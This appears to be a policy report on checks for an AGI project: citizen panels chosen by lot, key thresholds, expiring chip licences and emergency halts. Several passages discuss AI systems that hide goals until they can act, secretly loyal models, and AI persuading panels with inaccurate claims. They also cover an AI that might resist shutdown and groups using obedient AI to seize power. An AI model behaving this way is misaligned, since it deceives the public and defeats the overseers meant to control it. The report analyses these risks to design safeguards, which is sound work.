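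Quotas make the panel resemble the population, but they give volunteers unequal chances of being chosen. Suppose 35% of the population are graduates, but 180 of 300 volunteers are. If a panel of 100 must have 35 graduates, each graduate has a 19% chance of a place and everyone else has a 54% chance. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents methods that keep these chances as close to equal as the quotas allow.

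A graduate who hid her degree would almost triple her chance of selection. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) studies ways of drawing the panel that limit what a volunteer can gain by lying. An AGI project could also check diplomas and addresses. Traits that nobody records, such as greed or trust in the government, would be harder to correct for, so a panel can match the population in age, sex and education and still consist of unusually ambitious people.

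Many existing methods choose from only a few possible panels, so some volunteers nearly always appear together. De Azevedo and Gölz's method gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance, as if the organisers drew 100 names at random and redrew until the panel met them. Redrawing would take far too long in practice, but their shortcut worked for 78 of 86 real assemblies. Because every valid panel is equally likely, a briber has little idea whom to approach before the draw, and organisers can't quietly prefer one valid panel to another. They can still influence the result through the quotas they set.

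Organisers must also expect some members to leave, and *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes a way to choose a panel that takes this into account. Dropouts matter more for keyholders than for advisers, because a panel that loses too many members may be unable to reach the majority it needs to turn its key.

### Three ways to give citizens a key

The simplest design gives keys to individual citizens. Suppose six officials and three citizens hold one key each. The officials can take a step that needs six keys on their own, but a step that needs seven also requires at least one citizen. The table covers the case where somebody already controls all six officials and has a one-in-five chance of winning over each citizen, independently of the others.

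| Keys needed | Citizens the officials need | Chance of winning them over | Officials who can block a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | No citizen needed | 4 |
| 7 | One | 49% | 3 |
| 8 | Two | 10% | 2 |
| 9 | All three | 0.8% | 1 |

With a threshold of seven, anyone who controls the officials has an almost even chance of finding one citizen who will go along, so the citizens' veto is weaker than it looks. Raising the threshold to nine protects much better against this, but it also lets any single official stop everything.

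In another design, a panel of citizens decides by majority vote whether to turn one key. A panel is harder to corrupt than one person, but this makes no difference if the officials don't need its key, as when eight officials hold the other keys and a step needs only six keys.

The strongest design gives a citizens' chamber a veto by requiring its consent, as well as that of six of nine officials, for every step of a certain kind. The project can build this rule into the encryption by splitting the decryption key into two numbers that add up to it. If the key is 7, the chamber might get 4, while the officials divide 3 among themselves by secret sharing. (In a real system, neither number alone would reveal anything about the key.) Because a secretary who kept the chamber's number would hold the veto, the members should also divide it by secret sharing, so that a majority has to agree to use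 it.

A chamber that can block every step could also block a shutdown, so shutdowns should not need its consent. An international project would have to decide whose citizens enter the draw. If Forethought's nine founding states held one lottery across their populations, about 45% of the seats would go to Americans, and more than 90% of the world's people would have no chance of a seat.

### Individual bribes and shared influence

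The next table shows an outsider's chance of winning over a single citizen, a majority of a 12-member panel (at least seven) or a majority of a 100-member chamber (at least 51), depending on what share of people he can win over.

| Share of people he can win over | One citizen | Panel of 12 | Chamber of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.4% | Almost zero |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 39% | 46% |
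| 60% | 60% | 67% | 97% |

If a fifth of people would take a bribe, a panel of 12 citizens is about 50 times less likely to be captured than one citizen. But if all the members hear the same misleading expert or use the same AI assistant, and this sways half of the people exposed to it, the chance of capture rises from 0.4% to 39%. It stays below 50% only because a tie counts as a refusal. An outsider who wants to block a step needs only six of the 12 members, so the chance of success is 1.9% with individual bribes and 61% with the shared influence.

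A larger body protects better against bribery but not against an influence that reaches most of the public. An influence that reaches 60% of the public would capture a chamber of 100 almost every time, because a representative chamber reflects the public's views however they were formed. If 60% of well-informed citizens opposed a change to the model specification, a majority of the chamber would oppose it 97% of the time, compared with 67% for a panel of 12. The panel is therefore a poor way to find out what the public wants, though it can still make a bribe much harder to arrange.

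The project should publish only the panel's decision and keep each member's vote secret. Otherwise a briber could make the cheap offers for decisive votes described earlier. Publishing panel members' names would do little to make them accountable, because they have no voters to answer to and would soon be private citizens again.

### What people have proposed for AI

Writers on AI have mostly proposed assemblies that state goals or give advice. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Vergne argues that elections and legislatures are too slow to keep up with AI, and that standing citizens' assemblies should oversee AGI. He proposes parallel juries for safety, economic change, rights and the global commons. A "meta-jury" would settle conflicts between them, and an open ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert briefing. Vergne does not give his juries a key or a veto, so a project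 could apparently continue while they met.

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) imagine a global assembly that would set the boundaries of AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would turn these principles into policies for their own countries. Under their proposal, the United Nations would start the process, experts on AI and participatory democracy would help design it, and former assembly members would help govern it.

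By August 2026 Landemore thought there might not be time to begin that way. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes starting with a consultation through the AI companies' own chatbots, since these already reach around a billion people. Within months, the consultation would produce a draft statement of what people want AI to do and what it must never do. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, facilitated by AI systems. If time allowed, national and local assemblies would follow, ideally combined with referendums, and a global citizens' assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

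Landemore admits that the quick version has serious weaknesses. Chatbot users may not represent humanity, models tend to flatten differences in moral views, and the companies whose power is in question would control the software that summarises the answers. No court could enforce the result. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades, although many signatories violate it.

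DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, wants AI governance to be based on selection by lot and deliberation. It suggests that assemblies could slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and account for safety. It says it has no active project on these questions, so its AI programme contains principles but no procedure.

Lazar and Pascal (2023) point out in *AGI and Democracy* that a company that accepts democratic inputs still controls the agenda and decides where to accept them. They want the public to decide first whether to build AGI at all. An assembly with a key could enforce that decision, because the project would have to stop if the assembly refused. None of the assemblies proposed for AI could stop a particular training run or release. One Project's assemblies would come closest, since they would set binding goals and constraints.

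Members of a citizens' assembly are well placed to say how much risk a society should accept, what a model should never do, and whom it should obey. They can also set limits on emergency action in advance and judge afterwards whether officials kept to them. They would struggle to find out why a model broke out of its test environment, because that takes specialist knowledge and has to happen quickly. Sharing the technical details with them could also spread dangerous information.

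A citizens' key therefore makes most sense for changes to the model specification and to the rules on who holds the keys. Citizens could also have a veto over a release, but they would need to answer a narrower question than whether the model is safe. After hearing specialists argue both sides, they might decide whether the project had met conditions that an earlier assembly set.

### The dispute over rule by lot

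The case for giving power to people chosen by lot comes mainly from critics of elections. Guerrero (2025), in *A Lottocratic Political System Would Empower Ordinary People*, argues that large, wealthy donors dominate both American parties and proposes replacing elected legislators with randomly selected citizens. In Rutgers' *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*, he describes 30 legislatures of 300 citizens, each devoted to a single subject, such as education or agriculture. Members would serve three years and study the subject before making policy. His later book has 20 legislatures, according to Greene (2026) in *Lottocracy*.

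In her 2020 book *Open Democracy*, Landemore argues that a large random group can solve problems better than a more uniform group of politicians, because its members approach them in more varied ways. That variety would help keyholders who share a profession and might all overlook the same danger.

Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati oppose rule by lot in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024). They object that everyone who isn't drawn would have to defer to people they did not choose and cannot remove. In earlier work, Lafont argued that the rest of the public could not know whether the policies chosen this way rested on reasons they could accept. She and Urbinati would use lot-chosen bodies to inform public debate and leave decisions to institutions that answer to all citizens.

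This objection is weaker against a veto than against a legislature chosen by lot. A citizens' chamber that can only refuse a step would not write laws, and the keyholders it checked might themselves be unelected. But if the chamber blocked a model that could speed up medical research, the patients affected could not vote its members out. An elected legislature could have the power to overrule the chamber, but then a president whose party controlled the legislature could get it overruled too.

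*Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (Landa and Pevnick, 2020) questions whether lotteries prevent capture. Elected politicians want to keep their seats, which limits how openly they can serve a rich supporter against their voters' wishes. People chosen by lot lack this restraint because they know they will leave office whatever they do. An industry known for giving well-paid jobs to former members could influence current ones without making an explicit offer. Even members who resemble the public when they are chosen gain powers in office that they could use in exchange for personal benefits.

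Landa and Pevnick also argue that the obvious remedies create new problems. Harsh punishments for misconduct would deter some people from volunteering, and those still willing might be more ambitious or more comfortable with risk than the people they were meant to represent. Compulsory service would avoid this, but they think it would restrict individual freedom too much. As with other keyholders, short terms leave members dependent on officials, while long terms expose them to lobbyists.

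Guerrero hopes that hearing from experts, advocates and members of the community will make up for what people have absorbed from media that powerful interests control. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* questions whether people chosen by lot would be any harder to capture through the media than voters are, and argues that some of his safeguards could protect elected legislators just as well.

In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Bagg accepts much of this criticism but thinks it applies mainly to legislation. Citizens who write laws have to weigh many connected issues, so they need long training, and whoever trains them gains power over them. He proposes "citizen oversight juries" that would meet for a few days or weeks to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether officials had favoured a company at the public's expense. Openly partisan advocates would argue each side, as in a trial. Jurors would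 have to serve if drawn, which would reduce the bias from relying on volunteers.

According to Bagg, when jurors are selected at random, powerful people cannot choose them, pressure them through their career ambitions, or count on them to share the assumptions of a political elite. Powerful people could still bribe or threaten jurors, but the police can deal with bribes and threats more easily than with subtle promises about a career. A jury that sits for only a few days also leaves little time to arrange either.

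Bagg's model suits keyholders better than Guerrero's does, because a keyholder mostly approves or refuses proposals written by others. But Landa and Pevnick's warning about jobs applies here too, because a company that stood to gain billions from one release would have to win over a juror only once.

### Evidence from citizens' assemblies and grand juries

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate brought 150 people together for seven long weekends over about nine months in 2019 and 2020, and they produced 149 proposals. In Ireland, 99 citizens considered abortion over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, and in May 2018 voters followed their advice and changed the constitution by referendum. Assemblies on this scale could fit into the months available for changing a model specification, but they would take too long for most release decisions.

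Assembly members seem to learn from deliberation. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* proposes large juries that would choose between bills written by elected legislators. The proposal relies on findings that organised deliberation increases knowledge and reduces polarisation. But according to the same paper, the information people received in a 2003 Australian experiment had a larger effect than their discussions with one another. That makes the choice of experts and documents especially important.

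Organisers had considerable influence over the French convention. A committee oversaw the process, experts advised the members, and lawyers helped turn the members' ideas into legal text. This does not prove that anyone manipulated the citizens, but an AGI project that organised its own citizens' panel could use the same roles to get the answer it wanted. Critics of the project should therefore choose half of the experts, and a body the project does not control should employ the facilitators.

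The same convention shows how hard it is to measure whether governments follow an assembly's advice. Vergne claims that more than 60% of its proposals have become policy, while the forum post *Can democracy be improved with random selection* says that parliament significantly weakened them. Both could be true if the 60% includes proposals that became law in a much milder form. In early 2021, the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

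Landa and Pevnick warn against judging assemblies with binding power by how advisory ones behave. Outsiders have little reason to bribe or mislead an assembly whose advice the government can ignore, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how citizens would act once they held a key.

American federal grand juries are a better test of binding power. Each consists of 16 to 23 citizens drawn at random. They meet in secret for up to 18 months, and prosecutors need 12 of them to agree before charging someone with a serious federal crime. Only the prosecutor presents a case, and grand juries rarely resist. In the year to September 2010, federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and grand juries refused to indict in 11. (Many of those cases never needed a grand jury, and prosecutors tend to drop weak ones before asking.)

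Yet grand juries can refuse in important cases. In December 2025, grand juries in Virginia twice declined to indict New York's attorney general, Letitia James, whom President Trump had publicly urged his Justice Department to prosecute. Another grand jury had indicted her in October, but a judge dismissed that case because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. Prosecutors were free to keep asking new grand juries. A project should instead have to wait, or show new evidence, before it puts a rejected proposal to another panel.

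### Could an AI persuade the panel?

AI systems can already change people's opinions more effectively than expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a person or an AI, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

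AI moved opinions about 14 points further than the control conversation did. It beat randomly recruited members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition by 4.6. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching that included practice against the AI, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

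The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

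Among participants who at first opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people. Suppose all 12 members of a panel opposed a release, and each decided alone after one such conversation. The chance that at least seven would then support it would be about 33% with an AI and 1–7% with a human. These figures are rough, but they make it plausible that a shared influence could sway half of a panel.

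The experiment's participants were online volunteers who discussed ordinary policies with strangers. Unlike them, members of a real panel would talk to one another, hear from opponents and perhaps take several days over one decision. They would also know that the outcome mattered, and people may be harder to persuade when a mistake could be dangerous. But an AGI might be far more persuasive than the models in this study.

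Persuasion also affected how much people donated. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A waiting period between the last briefing and the vote might therefore help, but the study does not show how much the effect would fade within a week or two.

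Vergne wants assembly members to use open-source AI assistants to explain expert evidence and look for counter-arguments. But if everyone uses the same assistant, one hidden bias could reach the whole panel. It would be safer to give members short written cases from both sides, with the sources checked, and to limit any AI's responses to the length and speed of a human's. Organisers should also test what members have learned instead of asking them how much they learned. In the experiments, people's sense that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

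### ICANN's volunteer keyholders

Volunteers already hold keys for an important part of the internet. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, protects a cryptographic key that lets computers check that the top-level directory of internet addresses is genuine. Since 2010 it has used the key about four times a year, in public ceremonies at secure sites in California and Virginia. Each site has seven volunteers, who keep the physical keys to safe deposit boxes. Staff need the contents of these boxes to switch on the signing equipment, and at least three of the seven volunteers must normally take part. Another seven people hold shares of a backup.

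ICANN selects these volunteers from applicants, not by lot, and most have long technical experience. That expertise helps them notice mistakes, but ICANN is choosing the people who monitor it. Their task is also much narrower than an AGI keyholder's. They check that staff follow a published script and do not have to decide whether signing is wise.

In early 2020 the pandemic stopped volunteers from travelling, so several sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff. The staff opened the boxes in April while the volunteers watched by video, then created enough signatures for nine months instead of the usual three. This kept the system running, but it relied on the staff behaving honestly while they had the volunteers' keys. An AGI project that draws keyholders from all over a country should have trained reserves close to each secure site, so that keyholders never have to send their keys to anyone.

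### Security clearance, threats and standing panels

Citizens need access to secret evidence to judge it, but vetting them for that access could let officials pack the panel, which a lottery otherwise prevents. Suppose 30% of the public would support a president's attempt to make an AGI obey him personally. A random panel of 12 would have a majority in his favor about 4% of the time. If officials could reject half the pool, and rejected only opponents, supporters would make up 60% of those left, and the chance of a majority in his favor would rise to 67%.

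Officials who deny clearance to a citizen chosen by lot should have to give a specific reason, such as undisclosed payments from a foreign government, and a court should be able to overrule them. Citizens may not need full clearance, though. American jurors can hear classified evidence in criminal trials without it, under secrecy rules that the judge enforces. Sharing technical details that could help someone steal or copy a model would be riskier, so citizens could see the arguments and test results while cleared specialists checked the rest.

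The project could protect citizens from threats and bribes by keeping their names secret until some time after the decision. But secrecy makes it easier to rig the draw, so organisers could give each volunteer a number, draw the numbers in public and let a court check privately that the people chosen match the numbers drawn. The citizens would also need bodyguards whom the project's leader cannot command, because the leader might be the person with the most reason to threaten them.

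Inviting, selecting and training a new panel takes weeks or months, and vetting could take longer. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* calls for juries of roughly 500 to 1,000 people but expresses doubt that anyone could assemble one within days in an emergency. The paper would leave most emergency powers with elected legislators.

A standing panel could act sooner. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent body chosen by lot since 2019 (*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, 2020). There, a standing Citizens' Council works alongside a series of citizens' panels (*Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, 2026). The council sets the questions and follows up the recommendations, so each panel can concentrate on one subject. The panels advise the regional parliament and have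 no veto.

An AGI project could keep 60 citizens trained and vetted, and draw 12 of them by lot for each decision. If an outsider had secretly bribed 12 of the 60, they would make up a majority of the panel about once in a thousand draws. The panel could meet within a day or two, which is fast enough for deciding whether to resume a halted run or approve a release, but too slow to stop an attack that lasts hours.

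If the same 60 people served for years, they would get to know the project's staff and might begin to think like them, as Landa and Pevnick's trade-off implies. A fixed term of about a year, with a few members leaving each month, would limit this and still leave experienced members to help newcomers. Changes to the model specification can wait for a new chamber of 100 or more people who have never worked with the project.

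## Whether the checks bind a captured group, and how to combine them

Six keyholders who command an AGI could ignore a legislature's vote, a recall or a court order. Most checks work only because people enforce them, as when a guard turns away a dismissed official. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups warns that once loyal AI systems have replaced those people, even strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing.

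The objection holds for a group that already has a loyal AI workforce, but it is weaker before then. While the project still needs people to run its data centres and guard its buildings, those people can learn from a court order whom to obey. Forethought also suggests that leaders may think about seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so a check might prevent an open confrontation even if it would fail once one began.

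Once the group no longer needs people, a check has to withhold something the machines need. Each of the five additions has one version that relies on obedience and another that engineers could try to build in.

| Addition | What a captured group could do | What engineers could build in |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Act without asking the legislature | Permission that expires unless the legislature signs a renewal |
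| Published votes | Stop publishing, or publish false records | Chips that accept only orders already entered in a public log |
| Term limits | Stay in office | Signing keys that expire on a fixed date |
| Recall | Keep using a dismissed keyholder's key | A list of valid keys that an outside court can change |
| Citizens chosen by lot | Never convene them | A key share or signature that only the citizens can supply |

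### What engineers could build in

The simplest measure is to split the decryption key so that the keyholders cannot use it without a share held by a legislature or a citizens' panel. The mathematics for splitting keys this way is decades old. But the share offers little protection if the project's own guards control the safe it is kept in, and a group with an AGI could still threaten or deceive the people who hold the share.

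A fixed delay between approval and action gives courts, journalists and other keyholders time to respond. Arbitrum already delays its non-emergency software changes this way. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation to argue that compulsory delays slow the most capable systems most. In the simulation, an ordinary agent picked the best available option 10% of the time and a superintelligent agent did so 90% of the time. Otherwise, both chose at random. In a digital setting, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one. When ten of the 100 possible improvements required a slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast.

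That result is mostly arithmetic, since adding 3.2 days to both a one-day task and an 8.6-day task has the same effect. The simulation also leaves out competition, but it suggests why a project would want to remove its delays. A wait that hardly matters to human researchers could take up most of an AGI's schedule, and Luuk warns that people have an incentive to erode approval steps that slow them down.

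A licence that expires is harder to evade than an order to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, observe that a chip's owner can block a stop signal by controlling which messages reach the chip. The owner can't forge a licence renewal, though, so Petrie and colleagues consider a time-limited licence the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely.

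A captured group would then lose its AGI when the licence ran out. A 60-day licence might leave six conspirators almost two months, which could be enough to seize power. A one-day licence would leave them much less time, but a broken network link could then shut down a service that hospitals depend on.

A licence needs hardware that enforces it, because whoever runs the computers can rewrite ordinary software. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what goes in and out. The processor could block any large training run that lacked the right signatures, and it could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips can use them. If anybody tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

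Somebody must be able to update the rules on these chips, and whoever can do so controls everything else. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the chips accept new rules only if every one of a small set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, has signed them. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, and the chips would lock if no new set replaced it.

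If every approver must sign, one could pressure the rest by refusing, so Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the existing rules. With only three approvers, two could still join forces against the third. Unanimity also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can become. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign any change that would free other states from the rules.

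The same problem would arise within a single project. If six of nine keyholders could update the chips, they could delete the requirement for a citizens' panel. A change to the rules should therefore need the consent of every body whose powers it would reduce.

Only part of this technology exists. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is working on it and lets outsiders verify what software the chip is running. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues noted that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread across several chips. Enclosures that could withstand a government's engineers, and processors that could enforce complex rules, were still proposals that might take several years to develop.

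*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers cheaper options, such as retrofitting existing chips or having the network hardware that connects them do the checking. Early systems might rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical security. A project that reached AGI before better hardware was ready would therefore still depend on guards who obey the law.

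### Unlocking a model once or approving each use

A key that unlocks the weights doesn't control how they are used afterward. Keyholders might agree to release a medical assistant, but its operators could then use the same weights to plan a cyberattack. Anyone who copied the unlocked file could run it elsewhere without asking the keyholders again.

Chips that never release unencrypted weights would make copying a model much harder. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief might need to break into only one such chip to extract a model. The thief could then run it on chips without this protection, and Petrie and colleagues accept that some of these will always be available.

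Requiring approval for each major use would give keyholders continuing control, but would take time. If a project made 50 requests a day and each took an hour to consider, one day's requests would take the keyholders more than two days of non-stop work.

The chips could not make these judgements for them. Petrie and colleagues note, for example, that a chip cannot detect whether someone searching a computer system for weaknesses means to repair or exploit them. A captured group could also split a forbidden project into many harmless-looking tasks.

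Keyholders could approve a class of uses in advance and vote only on exceptions, as with requests for extra permissions. Auditors would then have to sample the routine work to check whether someone was assembling a larger operation from small pieces.

### Training the AI to follow lawful procedure

The AI itself could take the place of the soldiers and officials who might have refused an unlawful order. Forethought recommends that the model specification require AI systems to follow the law. AI systems that do AI research should also refuse to help anyone get around security or make a future model secretly loyal to someone.

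Telling an AI to obey the law is not enough if it must also obey a leader. Forethought imagines a government training military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without saying which comes first. In some situations, the robots would carry out illegal orders. The AI's specification should therefore rank lawful procedure above any person or faction. For a multi-key project, it could specifically require the AI to refuse any major order that lacks valid signatures from six keyholders and the citizens' panel.

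Checking signatures is much easier than interpreting the law, but a properly signed order may still be unlawful. A captured legislature could also change the law. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the courts come under pressure from the head of state and allow a president to automate the government with loyal AI systems.

Whoever controls training could also remove the AI's respect for procedure, or only appear to instil it. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Forethought warns that a chief executive with obedient AI researchers could have them build a secretly loyal model, which would pass the loyalty on to its successors. Independent groups would need to examine developers' models, training data and code, and even then might miss a well-hidden loyalty.

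Training and hardware can partly make up for each other's failures. If six conspirators retrained the AI to obey them, the new version would still need a licence to run. If they broke the chips' protection, a well-trained AI might still refuse their orders. But nobody should need the AI's agreement to shut it down, because it could misread the law or have goals of its own.

### Whether voters would keep the checks

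Voters sometimes abolish checks on their leaders. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) cites new constitutions that gave presidents more power in Venezuela in 1999, Ecuador in 2008 and Bolivia in 2009. Between 61% and 72% of voters approved each one. To explain such votes, the paper uses a model in which checks stop a president from enriching himself but also make him cheaper to bribe.

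Suppose taxes raise $100 billion to redistribute. A president without checks, elected by the poor majority, keeps $20 billion and gives the poor $80 billion. He already has what he wants, so the rich cannot gain by bribing him. With checks he keeps nothing, so even a modest bribe attracts him. If the rich fail to organise one, the poor get the full $100 billion. If they succeed, they bribe the president with less than $20 billion and the poor get nothing. The poor do better without checks if the chance of a successful bribe is above 20%.

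These figures fit the version of the model in which politicians care mostly about money. If taxes raised $200 billion and the president still took $20 billion, voters would drop the checks at a 10% risk of bribery. An AGI that greatly increased public revenue could therefore make the checks less popular.

Honest courts have the opposite effect. If they prevented half of all bribes, voters in the first example would keep the checks until the rich had a 40% chance of organising a bribe. Adding checks can also help if each one adds another person to bribe. In an online appendix, Acemoglu and colleagues find that extra legislative chambers with a veto can make voters more willing to keep checks, as long as their members come from the majority. Giving the rich seats in the legislature can make voters less willing. By the same reasoning, giving AI companies seats among the keyholders could weaken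 public support for the arrangement.

For keyholders, this means that adding another body with a veto usually raises the total cost of bribery, while taking away members' pay and privileges makes each of them cheaper to bribe. The cheap offers for decisive votes are a separate problem, since they work even on well-paid people. A project should pay its keyholders well and also investigate bribery.

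The evidence for the model is suggestive. In a 2008 survey of 18 Latin American countries, poorer people were more likely to support a president who closed the legislature if they lived where an elite seemed to have captured politics. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that neither the survey nor their case studies establish the mechanism.

The model also assumes that the president cares about the group he comes from, and it ends after one round of policy. A president with an AGI might stop needing his voters, who would then be unable to restore the checks they had given up. A citizens' panel would do little to stop voters from mistakenly giving up the checks, since a panel that matches the public would probably also want to abolish them. A mandatory delay of several months and a second vote would at least give people time to reconsider.

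### Few keys to stop, many to proceed

Stopping should usually require fewer keyholders than proceeding, because a mistaken halt tends to do less harm than a mistaken release. Forethought's nine-state plan works roughly this way. Unlocking the weights takes six of the nine states, but apparently any one leader could use the kill switches.

The table shows the risks of making a halt too easy or too hard. It assumes that each of nine keyholders has a 50% chance of answering an emergency call within half an hour, and that an outsider has a 20% chance of winning over each of them.

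| Keyholders needed for a halt | Chance that enough answer in time | Chance that an outsider can force a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 87% |
| 2 | 98% | 56% |
| 3 | 91% | 26% |
| 6 | 25% | 0.3% |

If a halt needed six keyholders, three out of four emergencies would go unanswered. Requiring two or three would be better, provided the halt expires after a day unless four keyholders extend it. An outsider would have only an 8.6% chance of controlling the four needed to extend a halt. Keyholders who raise a false alarm in bad faith should lose the power to raise another, but honest mistakes should carry no penalty, or keyholders will hesitate in a real emergency.

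Even a one-day halt could be dangerous. A hostile government might trigger one to switch off an AGI that protects the electricity grid, just before attacking the grid. The project could keep an older, weaker model ready for essential services during a halt. Petrie and colleagues also suggest permanent basic rules that would let chips do small jobs or run certain approved models even after a licence had expired.

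Stalemate is more likely when many keyholders must agree to proceed, especially if permission expires. Four of nine keyholders could refuse to renew a useful model's licence until they won concessions on an unrelated issue. Letting five keyholders extend an existing licence once, for a month, would weaken that threat, but unlimited extensions would defeat the purpose of the expiry date.

Rivals might also keep working while the keyholders deliberate. Forethought worries that bureaucracy could make an international project fall behind. It proposes funding training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, and having members ban frontier training elsewhere. The project would then have enough of a lead to slow down at crucial moments. Larger runs would also bring AGI sooner, a drawback Forethought accepts in return for more control.

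The alternative is an agreement with the rivals. Aarne and Petrie calculate that two blocs could have reason to keep one if the first to break it had at most a 75% chance of winning the race, and the race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. They assume that victory is worth about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping it. The agreement looks better if catastrophe is worse than losing. But leaders might value victory more if it meant having an AGI that could dominate the world. If they thought victory was worth three times as much as the existing balance, breaking the agreement would be worth about twice as much as keeping it.

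### One deployment decision from start to finish

Suppose a project has trained a new model and wants to offer it to businesses and government departments. The illustrative design below assumes that the proposed chips exist and work. Three independent appointers have each chosen three of the nine keyholders, and the 12 citizens are drawn by lot from a standing pool of 60.

| Day | What happens | Whose agreement it takes |
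|---|---|---|
| 0 | The project submits its safety case, and the review starts | Nobody's |
| 1–21 | Keyholders and citizens hear specialists for and against | Six of nine keyholders and seven of 12 citizens |
| 21–35 | The approved order waits, and the project publishes the outcome and reasons | Nobody's, but a court can suspend a keyholder and cancel his vote |
| 35 | The chips accept a 60-day licence for a list of permitted uses | Nobody's, if the signatures are valid |
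| By 95 | The legislature votes on whether the deployment may continue | A majority of the legislature, or the licence lapses |

At any point after day 35, two keyholders can stop the model for a day and four can extend the halt. The 35-day wait before release is one week longer than the time between OpenAI's first warning about GPT-6 Astra and the start of that model's release. A rival with a doubling time of four months could improve by about 22% in those 35 days.

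Somebody also has to turn the legislature's vote into a digital signature. If the Speaker did this alone, he could withhold the signature after losing the vote, or sign without holding a vote. Instead, five members from different parties could share the signing key, with any three able to use it together.

The design is strongest against bribery. An outsider with a one-in-five chance of winning over each person would have about one chance in 80,000 of getting both six keyholders and seven citizens. Even if he succeeded, the licence would end after 60 days unless the legislature renewed it. Blocking the release would be much easier because it takes only four keyholders or six citizens. His chance of doing so is about 10%, compared with 8.6% without the citizens. He might also bribe the engineers who test the model, and neither vote would reveal this.

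A party that controls two of the three appointers can get past the keyholders by packing them. A citizen panel should usually stop an unpopular president. But if 30% of the public supports his plan and he can keep asking new panels, he would have an even chance of getting approval from at least one after about 18 tries, so the rules must limit repeat attempts. A popular president would probably win over the panel too, and a legislature that his party controls might then ratify the plan.

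Manipulation is much harder to catch. If a misleading safety case has a 50% chance of swaying each keyholder and citizen, both groups will approve the release about 10% of the time, which makes manipulation roughly 8,000 times as likely to succeed as individual bribes. Opposing specialists and independent tests might expose the deception before the vote. Legislators can also look at how the model has behaved in use before they renew its 60-day licence, but they would learn little if the model deliberately behaved well until then.

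Six keyholders who collude cannot deploy the model without the citizens' signature, and the two-week wait gives a seventh keyholder time to alert a court. But they may not need to deploy it, because they could use it inside the project to plan a seizure of power during the public review. The chips would therefore have to require a licence for large internal uses too, signed by both the citizens and the keyholders, and this requirement would have to start before the model finishes training.
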